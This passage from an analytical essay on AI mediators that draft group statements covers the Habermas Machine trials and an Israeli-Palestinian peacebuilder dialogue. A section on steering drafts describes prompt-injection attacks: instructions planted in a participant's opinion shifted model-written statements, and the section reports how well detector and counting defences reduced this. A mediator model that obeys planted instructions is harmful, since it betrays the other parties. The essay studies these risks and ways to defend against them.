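The gaps come from the judge model's scores, not from ratings by people in the minority. The model may have learned to give low scores to hesitant or unusual opinions whatever the summary contains, and the random groups can't rule this out. Each of the 4,500 human ratings comes with the rater's own opinion, so the researchers could check whether people with unusual opinions also gave lower ratings.

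These findings are compatible with the Habermas Machine's proportionate drafts, because the two projects define "minority" differently. In the Habermas Machine trials, the minority is the losing side of a yes-or-no question. In the tariff study, a person who shares the most popular stance can still count as a minority if their reasons are unusual. A text can weight each side by its size and still leave out reasons that only a few people gave.

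### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The British participants had no dispute with one another outside the experiment, whereas *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with people on different sides of a war. From April to July 2024, the researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, to find statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could make together.

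The participants were divided into three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. With only two groups, Palestinian citizens of Israel would have had to count as either Israeli or Palestinian. Each group first held its own dialogue, in Hebrew or Arabic, about its values, hopes and red lines. About 100 people took part in these dialogues, and about 120 in the joint dialogue that followed.

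In each dialogue, participants answered questions anonymously on an online platform and voted on a sample of other people's answers. A program estimated the votes they hadn't cast. The researchers then used *bridging-based ranking* to find answers that people on different sides both support. They scored each answer by its support in the group that liked it least, which applies the Rawlsian goal to groups. They also divided participants by characteristics such as age and religiosity, so a wrong estimate for one small subgroup could give a good answer a low score. They therefore added answers that did well under a second method, which the social network X uses for its Community Notes. This method estimates how much of an answer's support comes from one side and how much is independent of sides.

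GPT-4 received only the answers that had passed this filter. It listed the distinct ideas in them and then wrote a clear version of each, with instructions to keep the participants' wording. Language experts compared these statements with the original answers and revised them, and representatives of all sides had to consider them fair before the vote. The representatives also reviewed the questions beforehand and the results afterwards. In the final vote, every participant judged every statement, so no votes were estimated.

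Here are the ten statements that Konya and colleagues published, slightly shortened, with their support in whichever group liked them least:

| Statement | Addressed to | Lowest support in any group |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | World leaders | 92% |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | World leaders | 90% |
| An international fund to prepare a comprehensive solution | World leaders | 93% |
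| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | World leaders | 94% |
| A global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | World leaders | 93% |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | Residents | 93% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | Residents | 84% |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | Residents | 92% |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | Residents | 96% |
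| A regional coalition against violence and extremism | Residents | 92% |

They withheld the figures for each side, partly because someone could use them to stir up division, so readers can't tell which group gave the occupation statement its 84%, or how far apart the groups were on anything else. They also published only the statements meant for the outside world, so the table doesn't show how often the method failed to find agreement.

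The model had less freedom here than the Habermas Machine does. It could only reword ideas that already had support in every group, so disputed ideas never reached it. This restriction was a good protection against invention, and the experts and the final vote added to it. But the restriction also prevented the model from trading one side's demand for another's. Konya and colleagues suggest letting a model propose balanced combinations of ideas that wouldn't win support separately, and having participants criticise these combinations before a final vote.

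After the vote, someone still had to turn the demands into a joint letter. In the English wording, the participants had voted to include civil society "in peacebuilding discussions", but the letter says "all peacebuilding and diplomatic discussions", which is a bigger demand. The letter also adds sentences about healing and the judgement of history that aren't among the five demands. The participants' 90% support was for the demands, though they may well have liked these sentences.

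The main limitation is that all the participants were peacebuilders. They had chosen this work and were willing to join a dialogue during a war, so they were far more likely to agree than the governments, the armed groups or the general public. They also needed internet access. Konya and colleagues state that the results don't represent Israelis and Palestinians in general, and suggest that a future project could put the final vote to a representative sample by telephone and in person. They also didn't compare their process with one run entirely by people, although they estimate that the model reduced months of drafting to a few hours.

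### Whether agreement is the right aim

Konya and colleagues warn that searching for agreement tends to favour bland statements, and their results give this some support. The call to end the occupation, among the most contentious statements in the table, has the lowest figure. The right to self-determination has the highest, and it leaves open where the borders would be.

Something similar happened when Konya and colleagues compared the three groups' separate hopes for the future and listed "safety" as a shared vision. For the Israeli Jews, the word stood for free and safe movement for everyone in the region, while for the Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza it stood for equal rights and duties and a sense of security. They note that these statements aren't equivalent. Using one word for both still makes them look closer than they are, and a longer text can have the same effect.

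Some critics object to the aim itself. Tessler and colleagues named their machine after Habermas because, they say, he proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, considers this a misreading. In that paper's account, Habermas thinks that people who argue honestly have to be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their will. They don't have to reach agreement, and any result they do reach must stay open to challenge. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable".

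Palomo Hernández also objects to how little the participants do. They write and judge texts alone, and never have to answer another person's argument or defend a position against it. The machine treats preferences as something to satisfy, whereas deliberation is supposed to help people work out what their preferences should be. And because the machine always has to deliver a common statement, it cannot conclude that the positions are irreconcilable.

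Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but questions what kind of agreement a machine generates, whether it is morally inclusive, and what idea of rationality lies behind it. According to Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, the designers treated convergence as proof that deliberation had worked. The article cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict however carefully people listen. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* points out that the trials didn't measure trust, respect or empathy between participants, and warns of an illusion of consensus.

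In a follow-up to the trials, Tessler and colleagues take up some of these worries. They argue that designers can build fairness into each part of the machine:

- *Writing candidates.* The set of drafts should reflect the range of opinions in the group, with some drafts leaning towards each side.
- *Predicting rankings.* The reward model should be equally accurate for everyone. Where it is unsure what a person would prefer, the program can consider several possibilities instead of relying on one guess.
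- *Counting.* A group can see which voting rule the machine uses and choose another, for example one that gives minorities more influence.

The voting rule is the most convincing of the three, because anyone can inspect it. The other two are still mostly plans. The 2024 machine had no mechanism for making its drafts varied, and Tessler and colleagues concede that a model is unlikely to predict preferences perfectly and that its errors may not be neutral.

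Treating each side fairly also doesn't answer the objection that agreement is the wrong aim. But proponents use "common ground" in a weaker sense than critics assume, to mean what people are willing to accept for the purposes of a discussion, even if they don't deeply believe it. A statement can include both where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which gives a later vote or negotiation a clear starting point. Proponents describe the machine's output as a proposal that participants can criticise and reject.

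A machine could report disagreements in its drafts, but the 2024 version learned from statements that participants rated highly and chose drafts by predicted agreement. It would report a disagreement only if people happened to like statements that did so. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes requiring every draft to include a line naming the value conflicts it leaves unresolved. The parties could then endorse a text without implying that it settles every disagreement.

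The trials contradict one part of the criticism, that using the machine forces people to agree. Most groups in the first experiment were still divided afterwards, and opinions on Brexit didn't change. Palomo Hernández also describes the machine's approach to fairness as utilitarian. That description fits its 2022 predecessor better, because the Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of adding up scores.

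The objection about isolation is stronger. Participants in the control experiment read each other's opinions, but participants didn't talk to one another in any of the trials. A conversation might have brought them closer than the machine did, or driven them further apart. Tessler and colleagues describe surveys in which participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether participants came to trust or respect each other more.

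In the peacebuilders' project, conversation helped clarify one of the Israeli group's red lines, which ruled out any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian organisers discussed it, some worried that it would also forbid explaining why the attack had happened. They worked out that a justification claims the attack was morally right, while an explanation only describes its causes, and the joint dialogue could then use that distinction. A model might have suggested it too, but the organisers found it because someone objected and the others had to respond.

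None of these projects involved parties who had real stakes in the outcome and were reluctant to agree. The British volunteers risked nothing by endorsing a statement, and the peacebuilders had a great deal at stake but already wanted peace. Tessler and colleagues list as an open question whether people would take part in good faith when the result mattered politically.

After a group endorses a text, researchers could test for hidden conflict more easily by asking each member separately what it commits them to. If everyone accepts a right to self-determination for both peoples, researchers might then ask whether that right requires removing a particular settlement. Similar answers would suggest that the group had agreed on more than the wording.

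## How a draft can be steered toward one side

Asking parties what a text commits them to can reveal a hidden disagreement, but it may not reveal that the text favors one side. A party can steer the draft by planting instructions to the mediator in its written position or by exaggerating what it wants. Whoever runs the mediator can choose rules that suit one side, and the model may also favor a side without anyone intending it.

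### Instructions planted in a position

A drafting mediator receives its operator's instructions and the parties' positions as one long text. If a position includes instructions telling the model what to write, the model may follow them. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Restricting access can't prevent it, because every party has to be able to submit a text.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tests whether a planted instruction can steer a draft, using questions and opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. For each of 62 yes-or-no policy questions, the researchers replaced one participant's opinion with such an instruction. Seven small or inexpensive models then wrote group statements with and without it. A classifier labelled each statement as for the policy, against it or ambiguous, and the researchers counted how often the label changed.

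Instructions in favour of a policy turned 79.2% of the ambiguous statements and 58% of the opposing ones into agreement. Instructions against a policy were less effective, turning 49.2% of the ambiguous statements and 35.3% of the favourable ones into disagreement. Ambiguous statements typically came from evenly split groups, which most need a mediator.

Direct commands and claims that agreement was impossible steered drafts more effectively than emotional appeals, fake experts or invented statistics. The models therefore seem to have mistakenly treated a participant's text as orders, more than they responded to its arguments. In nearly all the models, instructions that matched the manifestos of right-wing unionist parties shifted more statements than those that matched the manifestos of left-wing pro-independence parties. The manifestos cover different questions, which may explain this difference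 as much as the models do.

The researchers then added defences to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defences in place | Share of statements that shifted |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model deletes suspicious texts | 47.7% |
| The same, with each opinion reduced to a label and bullet points | 41.6% |
| All of these, plus training to count the opinions before writing | 20.2% |

The first defence had only a small effect. The second model caught 99.3% of the planted instructions and deleted no genuine opinions, yet almost half of the statements still shifted. Instructions that the drafting model never saw can't have caused most of those shifts. The researchers had kept only cases where the original statement matched the majority view. These models often miss the majority view anyway, so a second attempt would sometimes have missed it without any attack. The 57.9% figure therefore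 overstates the effect of the planted instructions. But chance is unlikely to explain why 58% of opposing statements turned into support when the planted instruction was to express support.

The biggest improvement came from training that rewarded the model for listing each person's stance and working out the majority before writing. Giving an untrained model a calculator for the same count lowered the rate to 29.6%, so poor counting was probably a large part of the problem. Even without an attack, the full set of defences changed the label of about 15% of statements.

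These defences may work less well in a negotiation. The tests covered only a few kinds of planted text, all readable by people, and an attacker can study a published detector and write text that it misses. Reducing opinions to bullet points also loses detail that a party may care about. An organised party's red line can look like a command, as in "Reject any text that mentions the border," so a detector that left every citizen's opinion intact might still delete it.

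A simpler safeguard is to let all parties read each other's positions in full before drafting starts, since they would easily notice a crude planted instruction. They would lose the confidentiality that makes it easier to be candid, so a clerk they all trust could read the positions instead. The thesis also suggests drafting in small groups first and merging the results, so that an attack would at first affect only one group.

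### Whether a statement should match the majority

The finding that 56 to 63% of statements missed the majority view without any attack depends on how the researchers measured that view. They had GPT-4o label 1,690 individual opinions as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous, then trained the BERT classifier on those labels. The classifier reached 98% accuracy on 600 opinions that were not in its training data.

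A label counts as the majority view if more than half of the group's opinions have it. Exactly half is enough for agreement or disagreement, unless the other half takes the opposite side. In every other case the majority view is "ambiguous". If two people are in favour, one is against and two are unsure, the majority view is ambiguous, so a statement that supports the policy counts as a mismatch.

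With three labels, choosing one at random would produce a mismatch 67% of the time, so the models did only a little better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the Habermas Machine trials, where outside raters thought the machine captured the majority's view better than human mediators did. The classifier may partly explain this. It learned from individual opinions, which tend to take a side, and its 98% accuracy applies only to those. It may be less reliable on group statements, which often support a policy with conditions or describe both views.

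Other mismatches may be real compromises. Suppose three of five people want to lower the voting age to 16 and two don't. All five might accept a trial in local elections, which the classifier could easily label ambiguous. A group that only wanted to know the majority view could take a vote instead of using a mediator. A statement that supports a policy most members reject is much more worrying than the trial, but the baseline counts both as mismatches, so the 56 to 63% is not a failure rate. Training a model to follow the majority, as the strongest defence does, could also make it worse at finding compromises.

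### Overstated preferences

A party can also influence the draft by lying about how much it likes each option. Suppose three parties score two drafts from 0 to 9:

| | Party one | Party two | Party three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft X, honest scores | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Draft Y, honest scores | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Draft X, party three exaggerates | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Draft Y, party three exaggerates | 5 | 5 | 9 | 19 |

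Party three prefers Y by a single point, but it overrides the other two by exaggerating that preference. If they exaggerate as well, X wins by 18 to 9. The scores then show only which draft each party prefers, not how strongly, which is the main reason for adding up scores. The Rawlsian goal is even easier to exploit, because a party can rule out every draft but its favourite by scoring the others at 0. If two parties with different favourites do this, every draft has a minimum score of 0 and the rule can't choose between them.

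If the parties submit rankings, as in the Habermas Machine, party three can only put Y first, which it would have done anyway, so X wins by two to one.

Majorities, like minorities, can gain by exaggerating their preferences. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) proves that when a system averages two groups' preferences, the larger group can always find a false report that gives it the result it really wants, whatever the smaller group reports. In a simplified version, a group with 70% of the weight wants a 6 and a group with 30% wants a 2. If both report honestly, the average is 4.8. If the larger group reports 7.7 instead, the average is about 6. A scale with a fixed maximum limits this tactic but doesn't always prevent it. Briman and colleagues, whose mediator looks for a weighted average between two coalitions' texts, leave misreported preferences to future work.

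When there are three or more drafts, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by ranking the drafts falsely. In the earlier Schulze example, nine people ranked drafts X, Y and Z, and X won. Two of them preferred Y to Z to X, so they got their last choice. If they had falsely put Z first, Z would have beaten both X and Y by five votes to four, giving them their second choice. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), voters can sometimes gain by voting falsely under every reasonable voting rule, a result that goes back to Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite in the 1970s.

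Those two voters had to know roughly how the others would vote. Participants in the Habermas Machine trials didn't know this, but party groups in a parliament often do. The machine also predicts the first rankings from written opinions, so a participant would have to write a misleading opinion to influence them. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine assumes sincere opinions, and that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use. A participant might, for example, criticize a draft they already like, since the revised drafts in the trials gave the minority more weight than the first drafts had.

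When a clause is a single number, the parties can remove the incentive to exaggerate by using the median. If five people propose speed limits of 20, 20, 30, 40 and 60 mph, the mean is 34 and the median is 30. If the last person asks for 100 instead, the mean rises to 42 but the median stays at 30. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) makes the same point about Francis Galton's weight-guessing contest, in which nobody could have pulled the median toward their own estimate by lying. But the method doesn't work for a whole agreement, because its clauses have to fit together. The median spending proposal may cost more than the median tax proposal raises, and any rule that repairs such conflicts can create new reasons to lie.

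### Control of the prompt and the rules

The operator of a mediator can favour a party without changing anyone's position. In the earlier table of three drafts, the utilitarian rule, the Rawlsian rule and the Schulze method each picked a different winner from the same preferences. An operator who saw those preferences before choosing a rule could pick the one that selected the draft they wanted and defend that rule as fair. Changing the weights or giving one party a veto, as PoliCon's prompts do openly, would also favour a party.

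A single instruction in a model's prompt can be enough to steer a draft toward one side. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examines a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain users' posts. On abortion, Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers traced the difference to one guideline that X had given the model. They could do so because X had published the feature's implementation, whereas the parties to a private negotiation might never see the prompt.

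Partisan drafting is less of a problem when it is open. On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy for investment and economic cooperation, recommended using AI to prepare for negotiations. He suggested asking a model what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then how to make it better reflect Russia's position and resolve Russia's concerns, according to a quotation on the news site APN (АПН, *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах*, 2026). He also said that people must always check the results, according to the news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ, *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев*, 2026). A Ukrainian report, 24 Канал's *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026), presents this as consulting AI about a peace deal with Ukraine,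 but the words it quotes don't mention Ukraine.

Negotiators have always tried to shape drafts in their own side's favor. The other side knows where such a draft comes from, treats it as a bid and can answer with its own. If an operator secretly put Dmitriev's second question into a mediator's prompt, the resulting draft might read much the same, but the parties would think it was a neutral proposal and examine it less critically.

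To guard against steering, the parties could agree on the model, the prompt, the weights and the voting rule before anyone submits a position. Afterwards each party would get a copy of everything the model received and every draft it wrote, and could run the same prompt itself. The drafts would vary, but if one party got less in dozens of reruns than in the official draft, its opponents would have good reason to object. Tessler and colleagues note that the parties would first have to agree to use AI, and leave open who should train and run the mediator.

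A right of refusal limits the damage from a biased draft. In the web-domain experiment by Yang and Nyarko, either side could refuse the model's revision and keep the original deal. People who had this option rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than the control group did. But this protection depends on having a tolerable fallback, so it does little for a party whose alternative is a continuing war. It also doesn't help a party that the others can outvote.

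### The model's own leanings

Even an honest operator could choose a model that favours one side. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models vote on 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted without unanimous support between 1946 and 2025. The prompt told each model not to represent any country and to answer only "support", "abstain" or "oppose".

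To compare the models with countries, Chupilkin estimated positions on a single scale from the way each actor voted. The underlying equation is

*Z* = βθ + ε,

where θ is the actor's position, β measures how strongly a resolution separates the two ends of the scale, and ε is random noise. A high *Z* means a vote in favour, a low one a vote against, and a middling one an abstention. This table compares the models with the five permanent members of the Security Council. The distances are averages for 2001–2025.

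| Model | Resolutions supported | Supported when the US voted no, and China and Russia yes | Closest permanent member (distance) | Distance from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 96.1% | Russia (0.248) | 2.411 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5% | 83.4% | Russia (0.144) | 2.269 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 65.2% | Russia (0.182) | 2.005 |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 36.1% | France (0.408) | 1.459 |

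The American models are furthest from the United States, and the Chinese one is closest to France, which is a good reason not to infer a model's leanings from its developer's nationality. The results don't show that GPT-5 shares Russia's aims, because the model approved almost everything and the United States often votes against texts that most countries support. Many of these resolutions begin with aims that few people would reject, such as a right to food. The resolution on that right passed by 187 votes to 2, with the United States voting against it. A simpler measure of agreement puts GPT-5, Claude and Gemini closest to China instead, largely because China also votes yes so often.

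Chupilkin gave the models finished resolutions rather than positions to reconcile, so the study didn't test drafting. Each model gave one answer to one English prompt. A model that votes yes to nearly everything might write balanced compromises, or it might accept whatever the more diplomatic party proposes. A model's position can also be close to Russia's on average but differ sharply on a particular issue, such as Ukraine. Newer models have replaced all four and may vote differently.

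Tsirtsis and colleagues studied a task closer to drafting. They asked nine models to rewrite people's posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. Gemma 3 12B, for example, pushed posts toward the "in favour" side on every topic but atheism. The models' stated opinions were only moderately correlated (0.41) with the direction of their edits. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to push posts the other way. A model's votes on UN resolutions may predict its edits to a party's text just as poorly.

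Even a slight pull can add up. In the simplest version of their mathematical model, an AI turns an opinion *x*, on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), into

*mx* + (1 − *m*)ν,

where ν is the point that the AI treats as neutral, and a smaller *m* means a stronger pull toward it. Tsirtsis and colleagues use this to study social networks, but a mediator also rewrites text repeatedly. Suppose *m* is 0.9, ν is 0.6 and a party's position is at 0.2. If the mediator condenses the position, drafts from it and revises the draft twice, the party's contribution ends up at about 0.34, unless its critiques pull the text back.

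A draft can also come to favour one side through training or summarising. Bakker and colleagues warn that their model may reflect the views of the British participants who rated its statements. Cunningham and colleagues found that summarising European Parliament debates in steps didn't remove the advantage of left-of-centre parties. PoliCon's drafts suited some parties better than others, though those parties may have been easier to please.

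The parties may not notice that a draft favors one side, and their liking the mediator doesn't show that it works well. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three allocating money to charities clearly preferred having an AI facilitator, although it didn't significantly increase their agreement. Using several models wouldn't fully solve the problem, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar biases in models from different companies, and averaging the models' outputs would preserve any bias they share.

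A better check is the name swap suggested earlier for PoliCon. If the draft keeps a demand for security guarantees under one country's name but weakens it to "security consultations" under another's, the model is treating the countries differently. To detect a preference for a policy rather than a country, the parties would have to reverse their positions, so that the side asking for a ban now opposes it, and see whether the concessions reverse too.
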